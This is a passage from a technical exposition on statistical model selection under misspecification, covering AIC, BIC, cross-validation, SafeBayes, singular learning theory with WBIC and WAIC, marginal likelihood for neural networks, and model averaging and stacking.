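They also prove a worst-case result. Fix q above 1/2 and a bound B, and consider all sequences of coefficients $\theta_j$ with

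$$\sum_{j} j^{2q}\,\theta_j^2 \le B.$$

A larger q means a smoother curve. The best possible worst-case error falls like n to the power −2q/(2q + 1), the minimax rate, and AIC attains this rate without using q or B. (The coefficients 1/j fall just outside this class because they would need q below 1/2, but the comparison with the best candidate does not depend on the smoothness condition.) BIC does not attain the minimax rate. For q = 1, Chakrabarti and Ghosh construct a curve for each n whose coefficients are all just too small for BIC to detect. Together these coefficients produce an error that exceeds the minimax rate by a factor growing almost as fast as √(ln n).

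### A correct model can also grow with the data

Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, explains why earlier papers had reached opposite conclusions about AIC and BIC in regression. He calls a model correct if it contains the true mean of the data. Which penalty works depends largely on whether some correct model keeps a fixed number of parameters as the sample size n grows.

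| Penalty per parameter | Selection rules | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AIC, LOO, Mallows's Cp, generalised cross-validation | No correct model of fixed size |
| Grows with n | BIC, cross-validation that holds out a share tending to one | At least one correct model of fixed size |
| A constant above 2 | Cross-validation that holds out a fixed share | A compromise, beaten by AIC or BIC in the case that suits each |

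AIC can also be consistent when only one model is correct and that model has fixed size. Its difficulty is telling two correct models of fixed size apart.

One of Shao's examples shows that BIC can select a wrong model even when a correct one is among the candidates. There are k groups with r measurements in each, and the analyst chooses between one common mean and a separate mean for every group. Suppose r = 4, the noise variance is 1 and the true group means have variance 1. Each extra mean improves twice the log likelihood by about 1 + 4 = 5, so BIC favors separate means only while its penalty per mean, ln(4k), is below 5, which is up to 37 groups. With 1,000 groups, BIC will almost always select the common mean, which has a squared error of about 1, instead of 1/4 with separate means. The model with separate means is correct for any number of groups, but each new group adds a parameter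 without adding information about the existing ones. BIC is consistent if the number of groups stays fixed and r grows instead.

Shao's simulations support only part of the theory. In 1,000 simulated regressions with 40 observations and five possible terms, two of which mattered, AIC found the right model 57% of the time, a close relative of BIC found it 80% of the time, and cross-validation that held out 25 of the 40 observations found it 93% of the time. For the case with no correct model, Shao fitted polynomials up to degree 4 to the curve $e^{2x}$. All six methods chose degree 4 every time, so the list of candidate models was too short to show any difference between them.

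Rudolf Beran, in a comment published with Shao's paper, objected that other methods do better than both kinds of penalty if the aim is a small error. Methods that shrink the later coefficients gradually towards zero have a smaller worst-case risk than rules that keep or drop each one. In the 1/j example, multiplying each estimate by n/(n + j²) gives an error of 0.0157, about a fifth below the smallest error achievable by choosing a model size. That multiplier uses the true coefficients, so a method that has to estimate them would reduce the error somewhat less.

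### What consistency means for a fixed list of wrong models

Even when no model on a fixed list is true, the models can be compared by how close they come to the truth. Each model's best-fitting distribution is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and the model's parameter estimates normally converge to it. The closest model, or the smallest of the closest if several tie, replaces the true model in the definition of selection consistency. This comparison does not require writing down the truth, even in an M-open problem, because differences in expected log loss equal differences in KL divergence.

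Nguyen and Nguyen, who also extended Yang's theorem to mixtures, prove a result of this kind for mixture models with a limited number of components. Under mild conditions, any criterion whose penalty per observation shrinks to zero will eventually select one of the closest models. This includes both AIC and BIC, because the gap in fit again grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds their penalties.

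The result does not guarantee that the selected model is the smallest of the closest ones. Nguyen and Nguyen can guarantee that only if the difference between the models' total penalties grows faster than √n. With 10,000 observations, √n is 100, whereas BIC's penalty on the log likelihood scale is 4.6 per parameter. They know of no general proof that BIC-sized penalties are enough for misspecified mixtures. The closest model may also be a poor guide to the number of groups in a population. If the data come from one heavy-tailed population and the components are normal, adding components can keep improving the fit up to the largest number among the candidates.

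For ordinary nested models, BIC still finds the smallest model that contains the distribution closest to the truth, though more slowly than usual. Suppose the true mean is zero and the true standard deviation is 2, but both models in the normal-mean example assume it is 1. The closest distribution in each model has mean zero, so BIC should select the small model. Twice the fit gap is now 4z² instead of z². BIC wrongly selects the large model in 28% of samples with 100 measurements, 13% with 10,000 and 6% with a million. When the models assume the right standard deviation, it makes this error in only 0.02% of samples with a million measurements.

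AIC makes the same mistake in 48% of samples at every size, because its penalty assumes that the model is true. The correct adjustment here is to subtract 4 units of log likelihood, but AIC subtracts 1. Van Ommen (2014), in *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ*, describes a criterion by Takeuchi that estimates the adjustment from the data. The estimate varies so much between samples that it is somewhat unreliable in practice. Leave-one-out scores make a similar adjustment automatically, but their error rate in this example is still 16% if each forecast uses the maximum likelihood estimate.

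### Near-certainty about two equally wrong coins

What happens when two wrong models are equally close but make different forecasts? Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, toss a fair coin and compare a model in which the probability of heads is 0.4 with one in which it is 0.6. (This is the geneticist Ziheng Yang, not the Yuhong Yang of the theorem.) Neither model has a parameter to estimate, and the prior odds are even. After x heads in n tosses, the posterior odds in favour of 0.6 are

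$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{2x-n}.$$

The numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √n, so the logarithm of these odds moves further from zero as n grows, in a direction that depends only on chance. Both posterior probabilities lie between 1% and 99% only if x is within 5 of n/2. This happens in 27% of data sets with 1,000 tosses, 8.8% with 10,000 and 0.9% with a million. In the limit, the analyst becomes certain of 0.4 in half of all data sets and of 0.6 in the other half.

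An exact tie is unusual, but a near tie causes the same problem at ordinary sample sizes. Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6. With 1,000 tosses, the worse model still gets a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets. This rate is above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. After n tosses, the better model's log Bayes factor has a mean of 0.0074n and a standard deviation of 0.364√n, so the mean does not exceed the standard deviation until about 2,400 tosses.

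The Bayes factor's protection against optional stopping would keep this rate at about 1% or less if the other model were true, but that protection does not apply when both models are false.

Yang and Zhu find the same behaviour in models with an unknown parameter. They compare two normal models with an unknown mean, one with too large a variance and one with too small a variance. If two models have the same best-fitting distribution, the posterior varies less. Suppose the true mean is zero, and one model restricts the mean to negative values while the other restricts it to positive values. If both models assume the correct variance, one of them gets a posterior probability above 99% in 2% of large data sets. If both assume a ninth of the true variance, this rises to 44%.

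Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists often get probabilities near 100% for conflicting evolutionary trees when they change the species or the model of how DNA evolves. Such high probabilities go back to the first Bayesian analysis of evolutionary trees, which gave one tree for five species of apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites in the DNA. The theory shows how near ties could produce these conflicts, but it doesn't show that they caused any particular result.

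Choosing randomly between 0.4 and 0.6 forecasts no worse than deliberately choosing either one. But an equal mixture of the two would forecast perfectly, because it gives the true probability of 0.5. Bayesian model averaging moves away from this mixture as data accumulate, whereas stacking would stay close to it.

### A regression that favours models that are too large

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report a failure that directly harms predictions. (A shorter, partly rewritten version appeared in a journal in 2017.) Their outcome Y is 0.1 times the sum of four variables, plus noise. The candidate regressions use the first p variables, for p from 0 to 50, and assume the noise has the same variance everywhere.

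In a control experiment the assumption holds, with a noise variance of 1/40. In the other experiment, a fair coin flip determines whether each observation has every variable and the outcome equal to zero, with no noise, or follows the same regression as before with a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance is therefore 1/40 again, and the regression with four variables is still the best candidate in both KL divergence and squared error.

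Standard Bayesian selection and averaging did very well in the control experiment. With uneven noise, the posterior favoured regressions with far too many variables. Up to a sample size of 100, the squared error was about three times that of the best regression, and the method underestimated its own errors. It recovered with much more data, but it needed more when the candidate models had up to 100 variables than when they had up to 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as evidence that it would never recover if the number of variables were unlimited, though they have no proof for regression. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems with these data.

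Observations that lie exactly on the true line have this effect because an average of many candidates can have small noise in one place and large noise in another, which no single candidate can. Regressions with different slopes make almost the same forecast when all the variables are zero, but they disagree elsewhere. Averaging many large regressions, each with a small noise variance, therefore gives a narrow forecast at zero and a wide one elsewhere, which matches the data and improves the log score. The average can even have lower log loss than the best single regression while its individual members have poor slopes and its squared error is high.

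The conflict here is between two measures of prediction. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that someone who needs the whole forecast distribution can use the standard posterior, but it should not be used when the goal is a good estimate of the average outcome.

### Lowering the learning rate

Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid x^n) \propto \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid\theta)^{\eta}.$$

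Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. With η = 0.5, each observation counts half as much as it would under Bayes' rule.

To choose η, their *SafeBayes* method tries a series of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log loss on each next observation. It takes the log loss of each parameter value's forecast and then averages the losses, whereas the usual calculation averages the forecasts before taking the log loss. A mixture of individually poor regressions therefore scores badly, even if its combined forecast is good. SafeBayes then uses the η with the lowest total.

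In a polynomial version of the experiment with 100 observations, SafeBayes chose η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, SafeBayes quickly found the regression with four variables. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach a given error, which is reasonable because half of the main experiment's observations carry little information. In the control experiment, it was slightly worse than standard Bayes. Choosing η by maximising the marginal likelihood or by LOO with log loss did not work, but LOO with squared error worked well.

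The theory and experiments behind the method have limitations. Its convergence theorem assumes a limit on how much the candidates' probabilities for an observation can differ, and normal regressions do not satisfy this assumption. The theorem also averages the posteriors from all sample sizes up to n. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their design as "evilly chosen" and say that how much the problem matters in real data needs further study. The effect was weaker but still present when the easy points had a small amount of noise. An analyst who sees that half the data have almost no noise should first try a model with unequal variances. A lower learning rate is more useful when the analyst cannot find such a model.

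A fixed learning rate does not solve the problem with the two coins either. With η = 0.1, the standard deviation of the log odds falls from 12.8 to 1.3 at 1,000 tosses, but at a million tosses it is 41. Other proposals replace the log likelihood with a different loss or divergence, or require the model to match the data only approximately. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites work of both kinds alongside SafeBayes.

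### Checks that can reveal the problem

Statisticians call Gelman and Rubin's preferred check, which uses data simulated from the fitted model, a *posterior predictive check*. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 520 heads. The posterior odds are about 11 million to 1 in favour of 0.6 over 0.4. But a coin with probability 0.6 would give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of 15.5. The observed count is more than five standard deviations too low for that model and nearly eight too high for the other. The analyst should reject both, but comparing them only with each other cannot show this. In the regression with uneven noise, the useful check is whether the simulated outcomes vary too much near zero and too little elsewhere. A check of the overall variance could miss the problem, because the average noise variance can be right.

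The choice of check also matters in work on evolutionary trees. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* includes an analysis of horseflies in which the parameter estimates passed a calibration test based on simulated data. However, the trees simulated from the fitted model differed slightly from the estimated trees in the relative lengths of outer and inner branches, which revealed a fault in the model of how the trees arise. This kind of calibration test checks whether the method recovers parameters from data generated by the model itself, so passing it does not prove that the model fits the real data.

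These checks are much less useful for the curve with coefficients 1/j. In a model with 100 terms, the waves left out raise the sum of the remaining squared estimates by only about 0.7 standard deviations. The change in selected size as the data grow is more helpful here. Going from 2,500 observations to 10,000 raises AIC's expected choice from 50 terms to 100 and BIC's from 19 to 34. If only the first 20 coefficients were non-zero and all of them were large, BIC would settle at 20. Ding and colleagues found similar steady growth in simulations of a series that no finite number of past values describes, and concluded that looking for one fixed good model is then unrealistic. But the selected size can also grow for a while when a finite model is true and some of its coefficients are small.

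Resampling shows how much the choice of model depends on the particular data set. The analyst draws many new data sets of the same size from the observed data, with replacement, and repeats the selection on each. With 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, about 10% of the resampled data sets favour 0.4, and about 5% give 0.4 a posterior probability above 99%. These results are hard to reconcile with the odds of 11 million to 1 for 0.6 from the original data. The LOO comparison shows similar uncertainty without resampling, since 0.6 leads by 16.2 with a standard error of 12.8.

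A small real effect can also make selection unstable, so instability does not prove that every model is wrong. How much it matters depends on the aim. Ding and colleagues point out that a selected model may have beaten close competitors only by chance and still predict nearly as well as possible. For the 1/j curve, an analyst who gets 80 terms from one resample and 120 from another can use either for forecasting, but neither is the number of waves in the curve.

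## Mixtures, neural networks and other models with redundant parameters

AIC and BIC both assume that the log likelihood has one peak and curves downwards from it in every direction. In many widely used models it has ridges instead, because different parameter values give exactly the same distribution. Statisticians call these models *singular* and models that satisfy the assumption *regular*. Mixtures, factor analysis, hidden Markov models and neural networks are all singular. Their complexity depends on the learning coefficient, which can be much smaller than half the number of parameters. Even with the right measure of complexity, looking for the true model and looking for the best predictor can lead to different choices.

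### A mixture with a component it does not need

Suppose a biologist measures n animals that may belong to one species or two. In the first species, the measurements follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A share a of the animals may come from a second species with mean b and the same standard deviation. The model is

$$p(x\mid a,b) = (1-a)\,N(x;0,1) + a\,N(x;b,1),$$

with uniform priors on a between 0 and 1 and on b between −1 and 1. If there is really only one species, a = 0 gives the true distribution whatever b is, and b = 0 gives it whatever a is. The correct parameter values therefore form two crossing lines, whereas a regular model has a single correct point.

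BIC's Gaussian approximation cannot work here. When a = 0, changing b has no effect on the distribution, so the Fisher information matrix has no inverse and there is no Gaussian peak to fit.

AIC's correction of one unit per parameter relies on the same kind of peak. In the mixture, maximum likelihood can choose the value of b at which a small extra component best fits chance irregularities in the data. A wide range for b gives many nearly independent chances to fit noise. For example, the statistics measuring the fit of a small component at b = 1 and b = 3 have a correlation of only 0.16. The amount of overfitting therefore depends on the range allowed for b, but AIC always subtracts 2.

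Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, notes that maximum likelihood often predicts poorly in singular models and sometimes has no finite estimate. Bayesian predictions do better because they average over all the parameter values that fit the data about equally well.

### Measuring complexity by volume

The alternative to counting parameters is to ask how much of the prior lies close to the truth. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameter values whose KL divergence from the truth is at most ε. For small ε, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, it behaves like

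$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A smaller λ means that more of the prior gives nearly correct forecasts. In a regular model with d parameters, the nearly correct parameter values form an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1.

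For the mixture, the KL divergence from the one-species truth is roughly a²b²/2 near the two lines. The divergence is at most ε when |ab| is at most δ = √(2ε), and the prior probability of this region is δ(1 + ln(1/δ)). So λ is 1/2 and m is 2, although the model has two parameters. The table compares the mixture with a regular two-parameter model, whose parameters are the unknown means of two separate measurements. Both means have uniform priors between −1 and 1, and both true means are zero.

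| Largest KL divergence allowed | Share of the mixture's prior | Share of the prior with two unknown means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.016% |
| 0.000001 | 1.1% | 0.00016% |

The learning coefficient also depends on the true distribution. If 30% of the animals come from a second species with mean 0.8, only one pair of values for a and b is correct. The same mixture model then has λ = 1, like any regular model with two parameters. An analyst who doesn't know the number of species therefore doesn't know λ either.

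Mathematicians have calculated λ for particular true distributions in many model families, including mixtures, Bayesian networks, factor analysis and deep linear networks. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) list these families in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* and give the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for any two-parameter model whose KL divergence behaves like a polynomial. They applied it to small networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer, and found that adding layers can reduce λ.

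### Watanabe's two expansions

After n observations, the posterior keeps mainly parameter values whose KL divergence from the truth is of order 1/n. The prior probability of those values is about $n^{-\lambda}$, apart from the logarithmic factor, and minus its logarithm is λ ln n. Watanabe made this argument rigorous. If $S_n$ is the average log loss of the true distribution on the data, the free energy is

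$$F_n = nS_n + \lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O_p(1).$$

The last term stays bounded in probability. The expected generalisation error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p_n)] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac1n\right),$$

where $\hat p_n$ is the posterior predictive distribution. The two results fit together because one more observation raises λ ln n by about λ/n.

With 1,000 animals and only one species, BIC's penalty for the mixture is ln 1,000, or 6.9. If we ignore random variation in the data, averaging over the prior gives a penalty of about 1.8. The regular model with two unknown means has a penalty of about 6.5, so BIC is nearly right for that model. For the mixture, BIC's penalty is too large by about five log units, so it would overstate the odds that there is only one species by a factor of more than 100.

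These expansions assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the parameter space is closed and bounded, the log likelihood ratio is an analytic function of the parameters, and the prior is smooth and doesn't vanish near the best parameter values. If the model doesn't contain the true distribution, the formulas use the model's closest distribution to it instead. The expansions then also require the average log likelihood ratio to be at least a fixed fraction of the average of its square near the best parameter values. Watanabe notes that this condition holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular, but may fail if the model is both singular and misspecified.

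### One learning coefficient, two sample sizes

Free energy and generalisation loss depend differently on λ. Free energy includes a penalty of λ ln n for n observations, whereas the expected generalisation error is λ/n per forecast, or only λ over n forecasts.

Suppose the closest distribution in a complex model has a lower expected loss per observation than the closest one in a simple model, by an amount K. The complex model's learning coefficient is larger by D. To leading order, the complex model forecasts better when

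$$K > \frac Dn, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac DK,$$

but it has the lower free energy only when

$$nK > D\ln n, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{n}{\ln n} > \frac DK.$$

If K = 0.001 and D = 2, the complex model predicts better above 2,000 observations and has the lower free energy above about 19,800. The table shows the complex model's advantage on each measure, with negative numbers where the simple model is better.

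| Observations | Complex model's lead in expected loss per forecast | Complex model's lead in free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.0010 | −12.8 |
| 2,000 | 0 | −13.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | −8.4 |
| 19,800 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 77 |

The complex model's free-energy deficit is largest at 2,000 observations, when its forecasts become as good as the simple model's. Each later observation reduces the deficit. At 10,000 observations, a Bayesian who started with even odds would still favour the simple model by about 4,500 to 1, although the complex model gives better forecasts.

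Counting parameters would lengthen the delay. If the complex model has 20 extra parameters but D is only 2, BIC penalizes it by 10 log n instead of 2 log n and switches to it at about 117,000 observations.

These thresholds are approximate because they treat K and D as fixed while n grows and leave out the ln ln n and bounded terms. A prior that adds three units to the complex model's free energy would delay the second switch by more than 3,000 observations. Random variation in the data can also move the switch. If the complex model contains the truth, the difference in fit at 19,800 observations has a standard deviation of about 6.3, enough to shift the switch by about 7,000 observations in either direction.

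### A low cross-validation error goes with a high real one

LOO and WAIC remain valid estimates of Bayesian generalisation loss in singular models, as long as Watanabe's conditions hold. But they are right only on average. Let $C_n$ be the *cross-validation error*, the LOO loss per observation minus the loss of the true distribution on the same data. Let $g_n$ be the actual generalisation error. Watanabe proved that

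$$g_n + C_n = \frac{2\lambda}{n} + o_p\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

The leave-one-out (LOO) error and the error on new data both vary from one data set to another, but their sum is nearly constant. When a model's LOO error is lower than usual, its error on new data is higher than usual by about the same amount.

The normal-mean example also has this property. When the true mean was zero, the large model led by z²/2 − 1 in LOO over n observations, but predicted new data worse by z²/2. Per observation, its cross-validation error and generalisation error therefore sum to 1/n, which equals 2λ/n because λ is 1/2 for one ordinary parameter.

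Watanabe tested the result on a neural network with three hidden units and 18 weights, using data from a network with one hidden unit. He drew 100 data sets of 200 observations each and sampled from the posterior for each. The generalisation error averaged 0.0264 and the cross-validation error 0.0298, with a correlation of −0.854. Their sum averaged 0.0562 and varied much less than either error. He estimated λ at about 5.6, whereas half the number of weights is 9.

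The same experiment shows how the *deviance information criterion* (DIC), an older Bayesian score that evaluates the model at the average of the posterior draws, can fail. Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit doesn't change this network's output, so two equally good sets of weights can average to zero, which gives a useless network. One version of DIC gave an average estimate of −35.1 for an error that was actually 0.0264.

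LOO can still be useful for comparing models despite a negative correlation within each model. Choosing the model with the lowest LOO loss tends to reduce the expected loss, but that model may not be the best choice in a particular sample.

### Estimating free energy without knowing λ

Watanabe (2013), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, introduced a way to estimate free energy from posterior draws. WBIC requires no value for λ. The steps are:

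1. Set β = 1/ln n, which is 0.145 for 1,000 observations.
2. Draw parameter values from a distribution proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power β. Physicists would call β an inverse temperature.
3. For each draw, compute minus the log likelihood of all the data, without the factor β.
4. Average these values over the draws. The model with the lowest average has the lowest estimated free energy.

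A small β spreads the draws out, so their average loss over the whole data set exceeds that of the best parameter values by about λ/β. Setting β to 1/ln n makes this excess λ ln n, which is the penalty in the free energy.

For the coin with 60 heads in 100 tosses, WBIC for the unknown-bias model is 69.46, and the exact free energy is 69.41. In general the error is of order √(ln n). It shrinks relative to λ ln n only slowly as the sample grows, so WBIC cannot be used to decide between models whose free energies are close.

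WAIC uses draws with β = 1, so an analyst who wants both scores normally has to sample twice. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, derived a relation between them:

$$n\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WAIC}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WBIC}] - \lambda(\ln n-1) + \nu + o(1).$$

Here WAIC is an estimated loss per observation, as in Watanabe's original version, and ν is β/2 times the expected WAIC penalty, computed from the draws used for WBIC. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν both equal half the number of parameters. For the coin, applying the equation to the WBIC of 69.46 gives a total WAIC of 68.15, and the direct calculation gives 68.30.

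When λ is unknown, Hayashi and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the variance of the values in step 3 by β². The analyst can then approximate WAIC from the WBIC draws alone. However, the error in the total is again of order √(ln n), which is about 2.6 for 1,000 observations, leaving out the constant factor. The equation shows how the two scores are related, but differences in WAIC are often smaller than this error, so an analyst comparing models closely by WAIC should still sample with β = 1.

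Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer's *singular BIC* (sBIC), published in 2017, uses maximum likelihood fits and previously calculated values of λ instead of sampling. Since λ depends on which candidate is true, sBIC calculates a score under each possibility and averages the scores, with more weight on the candidates that the data support. It suits families such as mixtures and factor analysis, where values or bounds for λ are available.

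### BIC can still find the number of factors

A rule can find the true model without estimating its free energy correctly. Factor analysis is an example. It explains the correlations among many variables, such as scores on school tests, by a few hidden factors, such as abilities. The covariance matrix of the scores is

$$\Sigma = BB^{\mathsf T} + \Psi,$$

where B contains the effects of the factors on the scores and Ψ contains the error variances. The model is singular when it has too many factors. An extra factor that affects only one test can take over part of that test's error variance, leaving Σ exactly the same.

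Nguyen and Hirose (2026) prove in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* that BIC can nevertheless find the right number of factors. With probability one, it selects that number at every sample size from some point onwards. The theorem assumes a fixed number of variables, a fixed list of models with bounded parameters, and independent observations with finite fourth moments. The parameter count used in BIC must also be higher for models with too many factors than for the model with the right number.

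The proof avoids the redundant parameters by working directly with covariance matrices. As with ordinary nested models, leaving out a necessary factor lowers the log likelihood by far more than it reduces BIC's penalty. Including too many factors raises the log likelihood by at most a multiple of ln ln n, because all the parameter values that reproduce the true Σ correspond to one covariance matrix. BIC's extra penalty eventually exceeds that gain. Any penalty that grows faster than ln ln n and more slowly than n would also select the right number of factors for large enough n. Since the penalty need not equal λ ln n, this result does not show that BIC approximates the marginal likelihood.

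If no candidate contains the true covariance matrix, the theorem needs two further conditions. All the models that come closest to the truth must have the same best covariance matrices, and the expected loss must rise at least quadratically with distance from them. The first condition excludes models that are equally close to the truth but have different best covariance matrices, because the random difference in their fit would again outgrow BIC's penalty. The theorem does not cover AIC's constant penalty, even when a candidate is correct, but Nguyen and Hirose do not prove that AIC selects too many factors.

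### Marginal likelihood and trained neural networks

In 1992 David MacKay used the marginal likelihood to choose between small neural networks, and around 2021 researchers revived the idea for much larger ones. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue that the marginal likelihood tests the prior, so it is the wrong measure of how well a trained network's posterior will predict new data. They accept it for comparing fixed theories, such as general relativity and its rivals as explanations of Mercury's orbit.

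They illustrated the difference with a curve made of sine and cosine waves at nine frequencies. One model used all nine frequencies and the other used only the first three. Both gave every coefficient a prior standard deviation of 1, although the true coefficients had a standard deviation of 1/d² at frequency d. With 100 noisy observations, the log marginal likelihood was 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 53.8 for the three-frequency model, a Bayes factor of about 65 billion to 1 in favour of the model that was too small. Yet the nine-frequency model had predicted better from about 50 observations onwards, and the marginal likelihood did not favour it until there were 297.

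The prior caused much of this delay. At the ninth frequency, it allowed coefficients 81 times larger than the typical true ones. When Lotfi and colleagues matched the prior to the true coefficients, the nine-frequency model did well with both small and large samples. The marginal likelihood therefore correctly reflected a bad prior, but the nine-frequency model can already predict well with 100 observations despite that prior.

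Their larger experiment compared 25 image-recognition networks of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled pictures. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened, the correlation turned increasingly negative, although accuracy barely changed. Tuning the prior's width restored a positive correlation across all the networks. But when they tuned a single prior width for all layers, the correlation stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks.

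These results are weaker evidence against the exact marginal likelihood than they may appear. Lotfi and colleagues estimated it with Laplace's method, which doesn't work properly for singular models. In their own simple example, an observation equals sin(w) plus noise, and w has a uniform prior between −α and α. Widening the prior brings in more values of w that fit equally well, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. Laplace's method counts only one of the posterior's peaks, so its estimate keeps falling. In a large network, it also penalises every weight, including redundant ones. The experiment does show that the estimate people could compute was an unreliable guide to accuracy.

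Lotfi and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, the *conditional marginal likelihood*, which leaves out the early forecasts, much as Fong and Holmes's score does. When they trained on 85 of the 100 observations in the wave example, the log conditional marginal likelihood was 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 11.45 for the three-frequency model. For the image networks, the conditional marginal likelihood rose with accuracy under both narrow and wide priors. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

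The conditional score can still rank the worse forecaster higher, because it includes forecasts made with fewer observations than the analyst now has. In the example with K = 0.001 and D = 2, suppose there are 2,500 observations and the score starts after the first 1,000. The complex model now forecasts better, but its total score over the last 1,500 observations is about 0.3 units worse. Starting after 2,000 observations would put it slightly ahead, but an analyst would not know that in advance.

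Neither score prevents overfitting if the analyst tunes a very flexible prior to the same data. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the average curve of a Gaussian process, a prior over whole curves, and chose the network's weights to maximise the marginal likelihood. The resulting forecasts were poor and overconfident away from the training data. A simpler example is seeing 60 heads in 100 coin tosses and then choosing a prior that fixes the probability of heads at exactly 0.6.

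### Does the Bayesian theory describe gradient training?

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training data. It produces a single set of weights, with no posterior distribution to average over. Watanabe's λ/n is the expected error of a Bayesian average, so it does not apply directly to a network trained this way.

Researchers have therefore turned to the *local learning coefficient*, which measures the volume of nearly equally good weights around a particular solution. They usually estimate it by adding random noise to gradient descent near that solution, with the same β = 1/ln n as in WBIC. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that this sampling is not guaranteed to converge, and offer their exact values as a check in small cases.

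The theory predicts which solutions will dominate in Bayesian learning. If two groups of weights fit equally well, the posterior increasingly favours the group with the smaller λ. If the group with the larger λ fits better, the posterior eventually moves to it, but only once the better fit outweighs the difference in λ ln n. The earlier thresholds therefore also apply within one network.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied how this relates to *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new cases well only after much more training. They derived formulas for the local learning coefficient of networks with one hidden layer that learn addition modulo a prime. For addition modulo 7, each hidden unit has 21 weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by a number and dividing the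 outgoing weights by its square leaves the unit's output unchanged. If the network is not too wide, a typical unit therefore adds 10 to λ, instead of the 10.5 it would add if all its weights mattered separately.

In their account, the network first reaches a solution that memorises the examples, and later one that generalises and has a smaller λ. Their estimates of λ during training followed the start of good generalisation. But they distinguish which solution a Bayesian posterior would prefer from when gradient descent reaches it. The Bayesian theory describes what happens as the number of observations grows, whereas grokking happens as training continues on the same data. Noisy gradient descent can sometimes approximate sampling from a posterior, but the theory does not predict how long the network will take to change solutions.

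In 2026, Levine described the connection between the two kinds of learning as an open problem, even for deep linear networks, where exact equations describe training in some cases. These networks learn in stages, with long periods near saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero but moving in some directions still lowers the loss. The usual definition of the local learning coefficient applies only at a minimum, and mathematicians have not yet agreed on a version for saddle points.

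## Predicting without choosing a model: averaging, stacking and one large model

An analyst who only needs forecasts may not have to choose a model. They can combine the forecasts of all the candidates, or fit one model large enough to include them. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, agree that combining models can be better for prediction, but add that many applications still need a single model, for example because people have to interpret it.

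### Weighting models by their probability

Bayesian model averaging forecasts the next observation with

$$p(x\mid x^n) = \sum_k p(M_k\mid x^n)\,p(x\mid x^n, M_k), \qquad p(M_k\mid x^n) \propto \pi_k\,p(x^n\mid M_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the prior probability of model k and $p(x^n\mid M_k)$ is its marginal likelihood.

This forecast is optimal if the priors describe how the data arise, meaning that a model is drawn with probabilities $\pi_k$, its parameters are drawn from that model's prior, and the model then generates the data. The formula above is then the true distribution of the next observation given the data so far. Any other forecast has a higher expected log loss, because the KL divergence from the true distribution to a different one is always positive.

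The guarantee for averaging concerns its average performance over all the truths that could have been drawn from the prior. Another method can do better for a particular truth, so averaging can be optimal in this sense and still miss the minimax rate. In van Ommen's experiments with linear models, versions of AIC that take the new inputs into account predicted better than averaging when those inputs differed substantially from the training inputs.

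Averaging weights models using their marginal likelihoods, so it is also sensitive to vague priors and slow to move from a simple model to a better complex one. If no candidate is true, all the weight normally ends up on the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence as the sample grows, so averaging amounts to selecting that model.

### Weighting models by their joint forecasts

Stacking, which chooses weights for the sake of the combined forecast, goes back to David Wolpert in 1992. Early versions combined point forecasts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole forecast distributions. The steps are:

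1. For every model and every observation, compute the leave-one-out forecast $p(x_i\mid x_{-i},M_k)$. The smoothed method described earlier does this from a single fit of each model.
2. Find the weights that maximise the LOO score of the combination,

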